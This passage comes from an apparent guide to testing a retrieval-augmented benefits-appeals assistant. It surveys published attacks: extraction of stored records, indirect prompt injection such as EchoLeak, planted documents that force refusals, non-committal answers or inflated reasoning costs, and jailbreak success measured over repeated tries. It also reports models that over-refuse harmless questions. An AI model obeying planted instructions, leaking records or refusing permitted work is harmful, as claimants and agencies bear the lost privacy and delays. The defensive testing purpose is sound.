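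More efficient attacks continue to appear. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a program to generate queries, without a language model or any knowledge of the target's components. Within a fixed number of queries, the attack recovered up to 96.9% of a knowledge base. It recovered half of a knowledge base with as little as about a seventh of the queries that earlier attacks needed. A query limit set to stop an older attack may therefore be too high to stop a newer one.

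### Extraction through ordinary questions

An attacker can also extract stored information without instructing the system to copy it. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack called IKEA, in which the attacker asks natural questions about the store's subject and collects the facts in the answers. The attacker knows only the subject, and in one version not even that. An officer who wanted to copy the agency's past appeals could similarly ask a series of plausible questions.

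Wang and colleagues ran 256 questions against five collections. IKEA's "extraction efficiency" ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 with no defence, and from 0.56 to 0.88 with a combination of input defences that reduced three earlier attacks to zero.

Extraction efficiency is the number of different documents extracted, divided by the number of questions times the number of documents retrieved for each. It does not measure the share of the store that the attacker recovered. With four documents per question, 256 questions can expose at most 1,024 documents. On a medical collection of 112,000 records, an efficiency of 0.87 means about 890 documents, or 0.8% of the store. On a Pokémon collection of 1,270 entries, a lower efficiency of 0.61 means about 625 documents, or half the store.

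The answers mostly paraphrased the documents, with a word-overlap score of about 0.28 on the medical collection. Paraphrases can still help someone copy the system. Wang and colleagues built a substitute system from the extracted Pokémon material, and it got 43% of multiple-choice questions right, while substitutes built from two earlier attacks got none right under the same defences. The original system got 92% right in a separate test with those defences, although Wang and colleagues call the substitute's performance close to the original's.

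Independent tests of IKEA found much less leakage. In *LeakDojo*, it achieved between 1% and 31% of the possible maximum. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Zhang and colleagues detected leaks by word overlap, which misses paraphrases. But IKEA's questions also retrieved a narrower range of passages than most other attacks did.

A second benchmark, which Xu and colleagues call KE-Bench, avoids the scoring problem by measuring retrieval separately. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on four collections, with 200 queries each. On average across the four collections, 24.5% of what IKEA's questions retrieved was new material. Three of those collections also appear in *Silent Leaks*, where IKEA scored between 61% and 87% on a similar measure. In KE-Bench,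 its average on those three was at most 33%, even assuming it found nothing new in the fourth.

The set-ups differ, so both results could be right, but they show that a score reported by an attack's designers may not carry over to another system. For the appeals assistant, the danger of ordinary questions depends less on average extraction efficiency than on what leaks. A correct paraphrase of one claimant's diagnosis would be a serious breach, however low the efficiency.

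### Defences and their costs

Qi and colleagues tested a defence at each stage and found none sufficient alone:

- A language model that blocks suspicious queries stopped most of the attacks, but not IKEA.
- A minimum similarity score, which removes weakly related documents, worked well against queries that did not resemble normal questions. It did less against IKEA and CopyBreak, another attack whose queries read naturally.
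- An instruction to the model not to reveal private text reduced leakage in most settings.
- An instruction to summarise the retrieved text, instead of repeating it, reduced copying by every attack.

The third result is more favourable than those of earlier studies, which Arzanipour and colleagues interpret as showing that such instructions were only marginally effective. The fourth result varied by language. Summarising cut one attack's word-for-word reproduction score from 100% to about 4% on Vietnamese medical questions, but only from 61% to 36% on Chinese ones. An agency that works in several languages should therefore test each of them.

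The benchmark's retrieval score can also rise without the attack gaining any documents. It divides new documents by all documents retrieved, so a defence that removes repeats can raise it. IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% with the minimum similarity score in place, which does not necessarily mean that the attack exposed more documents. Testers should publish the number of documents exposed beside any such ratio.

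Results differ on whether query screening can stop IKEA. Screening had almost no effect in *Silent Leaks* or in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, but the detector in *LeakDojo* cut IKEA's score on a financial collection from 13.6% to 0.3%. It also brought four of the other five attacks below 1% and the fifth to 2%. But when Zhang and colleagues disguised the attackers' instructions, scores rose to as much as 60%, or 30% with a second filter on the answers.

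A screen strict enough to stop an attacker's natural-sounding questions may also stop honest ones. Wang and colleagues tried two detectors for suspicious patterns in users' queries. The detectors caught 24% and 11% of IKEA's activity when set to raise a false alarm on 10% of normal use. They also replaced some retrieved documents with unrelated ones. On the Pokémon collection, this cut IKEA's efficiency from 0.61 to between 0.12 and 0.22, but the system's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to zero. Testers should run every defence on a sample of officers' real questions before treating its effect on an attack as an improvement.

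Removing names, addresses and other unneeded details from past appeals before indexing them is more dependable than instructing the model not to reveal them, because the model cannot repeat details the retriever never gives it. Some claimants can still be identified without a name, especially if they have a rare illness and live in a small town. Individually harmless answers can also identify someone when combined, so SEAL-Tag, a defence described by Xu and colleagues, tracks what a system has disclosed over a series of queries.

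### Permission failures between users

Records can also leak without an attack. Suppose appeals officers may read only cases from their own region, and the case-management system enforces this rule. The assistant's supplier copies every case into one search index that does not apply the rule, and gives the retriever access to the whole index. An officer in the north then asks an ordinary question about care needs, and the assistant describes an appeal from the south.

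Checking permissions before ranking prevents two kinds of leak. If the system checks permissions only when it displays citations, the model has already read the restricted case and may use it in the draft. If the retriever selects five cases and then removes two that the officer may not see, the officer can infer from getting three results instead of five that two hidden cases matched the question.

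Two defences in Xu and colleagues' survey deal directly with authorisation. AC-RAG applies detailed access rules to retrieved knowledge. Retrieval Pivot covers stores of linked records and checks permission at every link, so that a user cannot follow links from an open record to a restricted one.

To test permissions, testers need an account for each role and a list of what that role may see. For the appeals assistant, the roles would include officers in two regions, policy staff, the supplier's engineers and a claimant who sees only a decision letter. Testers ask the same questions from every account and compare the answers, the citations and the number of results. They should check both that permitted records appear and that forbidden ones do not, since a system that returned nothing would pass a test for leaks alone.

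Testers should then move an officer from one region to the other, withdraw access to a record, and ask again. An index that updates its permissions overnight would leave the old access in place for the rest of the day. Summaries need a separate check because a regional overview might draw on restricted appeals but carry no restriction itself.

### EchoLeak and leaks started by planted text

Permission tests, like most research, rest on the assumption that the person querying the system is the one who might learn too much. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes existing extraction attacks on retrieval systems and agent memory as exclusively user-side, meaning that the attacker signs up as a user and sends queries.

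A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files, did not fit this pattern. Researchers at Aim Security found it and named it EchoLeak, and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft's advisory describes a command injection that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to that rating, the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

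EchoLeak used indirect prompt injection as a means of extraction. Text planted by an outsider could trigger the leak while the assistant was working with a legitimate user's access. Checking that user's permissions would not have revealed the problem, because the user was entitled to the information and the failure was that it could leave the organisation.

The advisory shows that a widely used product had the flaw, but it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed against other systems. For the appeals assistant, testers should list every route by which its output can reach someone outside the agency. Removing web access and the ability to send messages closes the obvious routes, but the decision letter remains because officers write it from the assistant's draft. Testers can use the harmless marked text from the hidden-instruction tests to check whether details of other people's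 appeals get into the draft, and whether officers remove them before sending the letter.

### Dummy records, query budgets and coverage

Marked dummy records make leaks easy to recognise without putting anyone's data at risk. Testers invent appeals, give each one a unique reference and several unusual but harmless facts, and place them in a test copy of the store. If a dummy appeal's facts appear in an answer to someone who should not see them, the system has leaked stored information. The facts help testers recognise leaks in paraphrased answers, which may include details such as a diagnosis without the reference.

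Dummy records also show that the information came from the store. Several studies above use texts about Harry Potter and Pokémon, which a model may know from its training. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing answers with and without retrieval and testing recent material. An invented appeal avoids most of the problem, but testers should still ask the same questions with the dummy records removed, in case the model guesses a common detail.

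Testers should put dummy records in every part of the store, including those covering rare conditions, old cases and each region. Some should resemble the real records around them, because a dummy appeal with a bizarre illness is easy to retrieve, by accident or on purpose, and would give a poor estimate of how exposed ordinary claimants are.

Each role needs its own query budget, the number of questions testers may ask. The 200 queries in the two benchmarks might suit an officer over a day or two. A claimant has one letter, while a representative with 300 clients has 300 letters. Testers should record what has leaked after 10, 50 and 200 questions, since a system that discloses a diagnosis on the third question needs a different remedy from one that discloses it on the 180th.

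If each answer can expose five appeals, copying all 12,000 would take at least 2,400 questions, and more if any appeals repeat. An officer limited to 50 questions a day would need at least 48 days, which gives the agency time to notice. Three officers working together, or one person with three passwords, would need at least 16 days. The limit does not protect a single named claimant, whose record may take only one question to extract.

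Testers have to report coverage as a share of the whole store as well as of the test's own maximum, because a supplier could otherwise choose whichever correct figure looked best. Suppose the store holds 12,000 appeals and testers ask 200 questions, whose answers could expose at most 1,000 of them. The retriever returns 500 different appeals, and protected facts from 300 of those appear in the answers. The leak is 60% of the appeals retrieved, 30% of the possible maximum and 2.5% of the store.

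Even when the overall figure is this low, the leak may be concentrated in one group. If 300 of the 320 appeals about one illness were exposed, almost everyone in that group would have lost their privacy, although 97.5% of the store was untouched. Testers should therefore break the count down by condition, region and type of benefit.

An agency could keep a few dummy records in the live system and watch the retrieval log for accounts that retrieve them, or that retrieve an unusually wide range of real records. The software would remove the dummy records before the model reads the context, so an attacker could not draw their facts into a draft. This is safer than letting the model read dummy records and checking drafts for their facts, because the retriever would sometimes select one for a real appeal, where it would take one of the five places and might influence the recommendation.

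## Testing for degradation

An attacker who wants to degrade the system benefits from a refusal, a delay or a higher bill, and does not need any particular answer. For example, a former employer who cannot get the appeals assistant to recommend dismissal may be satisfied if it makes no recommendation.

A refusal to answer wastes a few minutes of the user's time in an ordinary search tool, but in a decision system it can harm the person concerned as much as a wrong answer. When a claimant appeals the denial of a benefit, the denial stands until someone decides the appeal, so each week of delay is another week without the money. Delay also helps a defendant who owes wages or a company that faces a complaint.

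Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, give other motives, such as a business's wish to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries. They also point out that a refusal is hard to recognise as the result of an attack. Models often decline to answer, and a refusal contains no claim to fact-check.

### Documents that make the system refuse

Shafran and colleagues planted one document for each question. The attacker knew the exact question, could query the system and could keep editing the document, but did not know which retriever or model the system used. On 100 questions from each of two public sets, the documents blocked between 28% and 73% of answers, depending on the model, the retriever and the kind of refusal the attacker wanted. The six models were small and open, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

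Preparing one document for this attack took about 160 rounds on average, with 32 variants in each, or roughly 5,000 queries. A claimant who receives one letter could not do that. Documents prepared against one of the six models blocked at most 19% of answers from the other five and at most 13% from eight larger or commercial models. But documents prepared directly against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked answers to three, one and three of ten questions, respectively. The low transfer rates therefore don't show that larger models are safe from an attacker who can query them.

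*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that requires no queries to the model. The attacker plants text that triggers the model's safety refusals, so the model refuses a harmless question when the retriever supplies that text alongside it. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the target questions from HotpotQA, but only about 25% of those from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

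Differences in retrieval explain little of that gap. The retriever returned the planted text for every HotpotQA question, about 95% of Natural Questions questions and 81% of MS-MARCO questions. Once the text was in the context, GPT-4 refused 79% of the time on HotpotQA, 27% on Natural Questions and 30% on MS-MARCO. A tester who tried only one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge the model.

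One planted text can also block several questions. Suo and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker could inspect the retriever and again knew the questions beforehand. They aimed 785 texts at 4,232 HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4 still refused 79% of the questions. Xu and colleagues also describe open-target attacks, which make a system keep refusing queries about a chosen subject. Testers can approximate these by planting text about one illness and then running appeals that the text's author has not seen.

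Systems that store facts as a graph of linked people, rules and events may be open to wider damage, because one false link can affect every case whose answer depends on it. Xu and colleagues list an attack called UKPA that degrades such systems broadly, but their survey gives no figures for its effect.

### Answers that settle nothing

A system can also fail without refusing. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, study "soft failures", in which the model discusses the question fluently but never commits to an answer. They planted one document per question and tested up to 100 questions from each of three sets, including one on financial advice. The clean system answered all of these questions properly.

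Across three small open models, between 80% and 98% of responses became soft failures on average, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. The models are old, and another model scored the responses for usefulness, although the researchers checked its scores against human judgements. Retrieving ten documents instead of four did not help. Counting refusals would have missed most of this damage, and users would probably have blamed gaps in the documents.

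In an appeals draft, a soft failure might be two pages on the conflicting medical evidence with no recommendation. Such a draft is sometimes right, because the evidence does conflict. In the blind trial of clean and attacked drafts, testers should therefore also ask officers whether they could decide the appeal from each draft.

### Attacks on cost and time

An attacker can run up a system's costs, a risk that OWASP lists as unbounded consumption, by flooding it with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys a newer method, in which a single ordinary-looking input makes the model do far more computation than usual. Limits on the number of requests do not stop this attack, and an accuracy test may miss it because the answer may stay correct.

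In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used planted documents to make models produce more output. They measured output in tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers usually charge. On 100 test questions, the strongest version of the attack multiplied GPT-5's output by 13.1 on average, compared with 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

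These averages include questions for which the retriever missed the planted document. If it returns the document in a share r of cases and the output then grows by a factor A, the average is

rA + (1 − r)

For GPT-5, r was 0.85, so A was about 15.3. In this version, about a quarter of the documents that the retriever returned to GPT-5 also made it answer incorrectly, although the paper's abstract describes the attack as leaving answers intact. A judge model found signs of manipulation in about three-quarters of the outputs, so someone reading the drafts might well notice the manipulation.

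In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one passage with contradictory evidence for each question, and reasoning models used many more tokens trying to resolve the conflict. The researchers tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two sets. The table gives their results for HotpotQA.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens, clean | Average reasoning tokens, attacked | Ratio of the averages | Average of each question's ratio |
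|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 8 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 7 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 43 |

The last two columns describe the same runs. If one file goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 10,000 to 20,000, the average of the two ratios is 11, but the total bill only slightly more than doubles. An agency concerned about its total bill should ask for the ratio of the averages.

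Accuracy rose under attack for all five models on both question sets, probably because the planted passages included the correct figure among the conflicting ones. A monitor that tracked accuracy would have recorded an improvement. Instructions to reason briefly cut GPT-5.1's increase to between two and four times, but cut DeepSeek-R1's only to between eight and 15 times. A filter that removed untrustworthy passages still left increases of four to eight times.

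Whether such an increase matters depends on the service around the model. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, GPT-5.1's reasoning time would rise from nine seconds to just over a minute, which would matter little to an officer with ten minutes per appeal. Qwen-Plus's would rise from 45 seconds to almost 19 minutes, longer than the officer has. Gu and colleagues argue that a fivefold slowdown is harmless if the system still meets its deadline, but a 1.5-fold slowdown can be catastrophic if it doesn't. They also note that delays can build up in queues and spread to other users through shared hardware.

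They recommend that a test report state the attacker's access, a count of the work done, the time taken and the baseline. The baseline matters because a tenfold increase over an easy file may be smaller in absolute terms than a doubling over a hard one. The report should also state the effect on the whole service and whether any caps were active. Most results on language-model services come from one research group and one configuration, so an agency has to measure its own service.

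Gu and colleagues prefer a cap on work to a detector, because a cap works without classifying files as hostile or safe. The cap must apply before the step that uses the most computation. If the supplier limits only the length of the final draft, the model can still write 50,000 tokens of reasoning first. Legitimate but difficult files may also reach the cap, so the clean test set for the appeals assistant should include some of the hardest real files, such as a claimant with five illnesses and 400 pages of medical records.

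### Decline without an attacker

Retrieval can make a system worse even when nobody attacks it. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The models should have refused every question. Another model classified each response as safe or unsafe.

In eight of the eleven models, unsafe responses increased markedly with retrieval. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful paragraphs were not the main reason, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets were safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of questions with safe sets and 31.5% of those with unsafe ones, so the overall rate was

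0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

More than four-fifths of its unsafe responses therefore came from safe paragraphs. An and colleagues read a sample and found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes. One used a passage about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added knowledge from their training, although they were instructed to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training on questions without documents does not carry over to summarising documents. They did not test this directly, but the change they measured shows that a supplier's safety results for the model alone do not describe the model with retrieval.

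Gemma-7B seemed to be an exception, with few unsafe responses either way. But it refused 22.2% of 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. Its apparent safety came partly from failing at the task. Relatedly, Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores were easier to block, though their main comparison covered only three models.

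Missing documents cause a different kind of decline. When An and colleagues replaced the relevant paragraphs with random ones, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 0.3%, but Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of questions correctly, presumably from its training. Answering from training is the more dangerous behaviour in a benefits office, because the model may apply a rule that the agency has since repealed.

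An outdated index has the same effect, but the assistant's output also cites a source. As Palanisamy and colleagues explain, a retrieval system takes in new knowledge when its operator refreshes the index. If the agency changes a rule on Monday and refreshes the index on Sunday nights, the assistant will draft appeals from the old note for six days. Testers can publish a dummy change and measure how long the retriever takes to return the new version and stop returning the old one.

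An agency that sees refusals rise in live use has to work out whether it is under attack. To prepare for this, it can keep a fixed set of reference appeals and a dated copy of the knowledge base. It can then run the appeals through the current model and instructions twice, once with the old copy and once with the current one. If refusals are high only with the current copy, something in the knowledge base has changed, and staff can look for planted, missing or outdated items. If refusals are high with both copies, the likely cause is a change to the model or its instructions. If they are high with neither copy, the incoming appeals have probably changed, perhaps because someone is putting disruptive text into uploads.

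### Measuring the change

Suppose testers run 200 legitimate appeals on a clean copy of the system, then run the same 200 with planted text. The assistant refuses to draft eight of them (4%) in the clean run and 44 (22%) in the attacked run. Testers can attribute the increase of 18 percentage points to the planted text only because both runs used the same appeals. If they had compared 200 appeals from March with 200 from April, a batch of April files with unusually little documentation could have produced the same difference without an attack.

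A system can refuse many questions even without an attack. Suo and colleagues found that, before they added any planted text, their system failed to answer 43% of HotpotQA questions and 13% of the questions in each of the other two sets. They removed those questions from the test, but they report one count per set rather than one per model, so a particular model may have made some of the refusals they attribute to the attack even without it.

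As with false evidence, the net figure can combine changes in both directions, such as 38 appeals that go from drafted to refused and two that go the other way. Shafran and colleagues count only questions that the clean system answered, so by their measure the attack success rate would be 38/192, or 19.8%. They also tested automatic rewording, a defence that rephrases each question before the search. With rewording and no attack, Llama-2-7B lost its answer in 11% of cases and gained one in 10%, so the net figure hardly changed even though different questions went unanswered.

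Overall accuracy can stay high even when a system fails completely on one topic. Suppose a test has 1,000 appeals, 40 of them about one rare illness. On the clean run, the assistant is right about 36 of those 40 and 874 of the other 960, for an overall accuracy of 91%. Planted text then makes it fail on all 40 without affecting the other 960. Overall accuracy falls only to 87.4%, while accuracy on appeals about that illness falls from 90% to zero.

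Breaking the results down by condition would reveal this, but a random sample of 200 appeals would contain only about eight on that illness, too few to distinguish a moderate decline from chance. Testers should add more cases from small groups, report those groups separately, and weight the results when calculating the overall figure.

### Testing the fallback

A refusal does much less harm if the system explains what is missing and a person takes over quickly. Testers can check the explanation by removing the only guidance note on a condition from a test copy, or by replacing the five retrieved appeals with unrelated ones. The assistant should state that it found no guidance on that condition. It fails if it drafts a confident recommendation anyway, or if it apologizes vaguely without telling the officer what went wrong.

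The stated reason for a refusal can itself do damage. Shafran and colleagues designed some of the planted documents in their experiments to make the system refuse on safety grounds or because its answer might be misleading. An officer who reads that the assistant "cannot provide false information" about a claimant may start to doubt the claimant. Testers can give some officers an appeal with such a message and others the same appeal with no message, then compare the decisions.

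Next, testers should follow refused and timed-out appeals until they reach an officer. They should check how long this takes, whether the officer receives the whole file and whether the appeal keeps its place in the queue. According to Gu and colleagues, whether a slowdown becomes a failure depends partly on the fallback policy. For example, if the case-management software treats a missing draft as "no grounds to allow", an appeal that times out will be dismissed.

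Palanisamy and colleagues call a central index a single point of failure. Testers can switch off the index in the test system and see whether officers can still find the guidance and decide urgent appeals without the assistant.

Recovery takes longer than removing the planted text. Suppose the agency receives 40 appeals a day and officers have time to decide five of them without a draft. At a refusal rate of 4%, an average of 1.6 appeals a day arrive without a draft. At 22%, the average is 8.8, so the backlog grows by 3.8 appeals a day and reaches 114 after 30 days. Once the refusal rate returns to 4%, officers can decide 3.4 extra appeals a day and need about 34 days to clear the backlog. If testers recorded recovery as the moment the assistant starts drafting again, their report would leave out those 34 days.

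### When stricter filters cause refusals

Filters against false evidence can cause refusals, because removing a genuine document leaves the model with less evidence. A common filter measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It would catch most of the attack documents in *Machine Against the RAG*, which had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents.

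The filter does badly against fluent text. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, a planted document looked more unusual than a genuine one about 55% of the time on Natural Questions, which is close to chance. The figure was 76% on HotpotQA, where a useful threshold would still have removed many genuine documents. On the financial questions it was 20%, so the filter would have tended to remove the genuine documents first. In an appeals office, the unusual texts would include badly scanned letters and clumsy translations, and claimants who rely on them would lose evidence.

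Defences against one kind of attack can also make another worse. In most of the comparisons by Shafran and colleagues, StruQ, a training method that helps models ignore instructions in documents, reduced refusals caused by explicit instructions. But it made their main attack, which contains no instructions, more successful in eight of nine comparisons. Another method, SecAlign, cut that attack's success rate to between 5% and 20%. Each comparison used only 20 questions, so the individual rates are rough.

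To weigh the trade-off, an agency needs to estimate how often attacks occur. Suppose a stricter filter cuts wrong drafts from 25% to 5% of attacked appeals but raises refusals from 4% to 15% of honest ones. If one appeal in 100 contains an attack, then among 10,000 appeals the filter prevents 20 wrong drafts and causes 1,089 extra refusals, or about 54 for each wrong draft prevented. If one appeal in five contains an attack, the filter prevents 400 wrong drafts and causes 880 extra refusals, or about two for each.

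Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on the results of the fallback tests. If a refused appeal reaches an officer the same afternoon, 54 refusals may be acceptable to prevent one wrong draft, particularly if officers seldom catch wrong drafts. But if it waits two months, the filter would delay more than a thousand honest claimants to protect 20 decisions. In that case, the agency could apply the strict setting only to documents from new or unverified sources, and repeat both tests to check that refusals fall.

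## Counting successes and judging the evidence

Judging whether a filter is worth the refusals it causes requires success rates, but these can mislead even when testers record every attempt correctly.

### One attack, three rates

Suppose testers plant 200 false items in a test copy of the appeals assistant's knowledge base, one for each of 200 appeals. The retriever returns 120 of the items, and 30 of the officers' decisions change in the attacker's favour compared with a clean run.

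| What testers count | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted items that the retriever returns | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Decisions that change once the item is retrieved | 30 of 120 | 25% | 18% to 33% |
| Decisions that change, from start to finish | 30 of 200 | 15% | 11% to 21% |

An agency that fears a dishonest employee with access to the records should use the 15%, because it measures how often a planted item changes a decision once it is in the knowledge base, not how hard it is to get the item in. If the publication process stops nine out of ten false guidance notes, only about 1.5% of an outsider's attempts would change a decision.

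The 25% figure is more useful for choosing a model or training officers because it covers only appeals in which the model received the false item. It may not hold for the other 80 items, which could be more or less persuasive than the ones the retriever returned. Testers can check this by placing those items directly in the context.

To predict how many decisions will go wrong in a year, the agency needs to know how often people attack, as well as the three rates. The employer who screened job applicants likewise needed to know how few of them had appealed. When one item can affect many later appeals, testers also need separate counts by run and by task, as in *MemoryDojo*.

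### Intervals and independent trials

A second test with 200 new items would probably not change exactly 30 decisions. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For s successes in n trials, with p̂ = s/n, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95%. For 30 successes in 200 trials, it runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. Three successes in 20 trials also make 15%, but the interval then runs from 5% to 36%, so the agency could not tell a minor problem from a severe one.

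The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and red-team trials often aren't. Testers may write 20 documents and make ten variants of each, in which case variants of the same document will tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With m variants per document and a correlation of ρ between them, n trials carry about as much information as

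n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten variants and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200 trials are worth about 105, and the interval around 15% widens to roughly 9% to 23%. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, treats this as an approximation and recommends also reporting an interval from a statistical model of the groups.

Testers have to state what counts as one trial. Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial if an expert sends 100 probes and revises each based on the last. In another of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a harmful response from Claude 2, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

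### What zero successes prove

If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound after a test with no successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no successes in 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. The agency can reasonably rule out an attack that works 10% of the time, but not one that works 1% of the time, which has a 37% chance of failing all 100 trials. Testers need 299 trials without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

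Repeated material also weakens this result. If the 100 trials consist of ten documents with ten variants each, and the variants of a document always succeed or fail together, testers have effectively run only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Kaur argues that clean results shouldn't be dismissed altogether, because their value depends on how common the failure would be. Suppose the agency wants to know whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. After 520 trials with no successes, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. More trials of the same kind are therefore a poor way to rule out rare but disastrous failures.

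A clean result is also weak evidence of safety if the testers would have failed against any system. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a copy of the assistant with a known weakness, such as disabled document screening. If the red team can't break that copy, its failure to break the real system doesn't show much about the system's safety. Kaur adds that a test bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of input it sampled. A hundred clean trials with typed letters don't bound the failure rate for scanned ones.

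### When the attacker can try again

An attacker with k independent tries, each with a chance p of working, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A claimant with one appeal has a 1% chance, while a representative who tries the attack for 300 clients has a 95% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that the tries are independent, so they don't apply to someone who resubmits the same letter to a system that always gives the same answer.

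*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the results of repeated attacks on an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when testers attempted each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded. The average probably stopped at 80% because some tasks were much harder than others.

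CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because some tasks, such as running a malicious script, were far more harmful than others, such as sending a harmless email. For the same reason, the appeals agency should not average nonsense words in summaries with wrongly dismissed appeals.

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one attack gets more tries than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had only one. With 392 independent tries, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

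Chouldechova and colleagues sent one model a set of harmful requests 50 times each, without any jailbreak technique. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model, although it used a different judge. A red team that counts the best of many tries should therefore also report how often simple repetition works.

### Many findings, one weakness

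A long list of successful attacks may contain only a few different ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated red-teaming tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 tasks for a small language model. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained the model to resist each collection, then tested it with three attacks not used in training.

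Training on PISmith's attacks, the larger collection, produced the weaker defence. The model then failed on 47.5% of the test tasks under the most successful of the three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once either tool found a technique that worked, it tended to reuse it in new wording, so thousands of examples may have taught the model to resist only a few techniques.

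The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 failures. The researchers had also picked those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but by only one or two tasks in two of those three. The study shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't establish that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

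Testers can group successes by the change that would stop them. Suppose 24 of the 30 changed decisions in the appeals example no longer occur once the retriever ignores guidance notes without a named approver. Those 24 are examples of one weakness, and the agency can fix them together. The 15% rate is still a valid estimate of how often this set of items worked, but it would be wrong to report 30 vulnerabilities.

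### How instructions steer the testers

A red team's instructions also affect what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to hundreds of words, and some did not define what counted as harm. The researchers then adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them to a language model acting as the red team. It produced 22,500 attacks on five open models.

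Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Success was less common when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, not much less than the 1.31 from changing the model under attack.

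The result for types of harm is the best supported, because the researchers varied the type deliberately. The examples and definitions came with the five original exercises, so their apparent effects could be due to other differences between those exercises. The study also used no human testers. Feffer and colleagues still have a strong case for disclosing the instructions, since an exercise cannot show that a harm is absent if nobody asked the testers to look for it. If a report on the appeals assistant lists no problems with past decisions, the agency should check whether the instructions mentioned them.

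### Errors by an AI judge

A program can identify some successes without interpretation by reading a value such as "allow" or "dismiss" from a field in the draft. A paraphrased diagnosis or an inconclusive draft needs interpretation, and testers often use another language model for this. Such a judge can flag failed attacks as successes, which lowers its precision, or miss real successes, which lowers its recall (the share of real successes that it flags).

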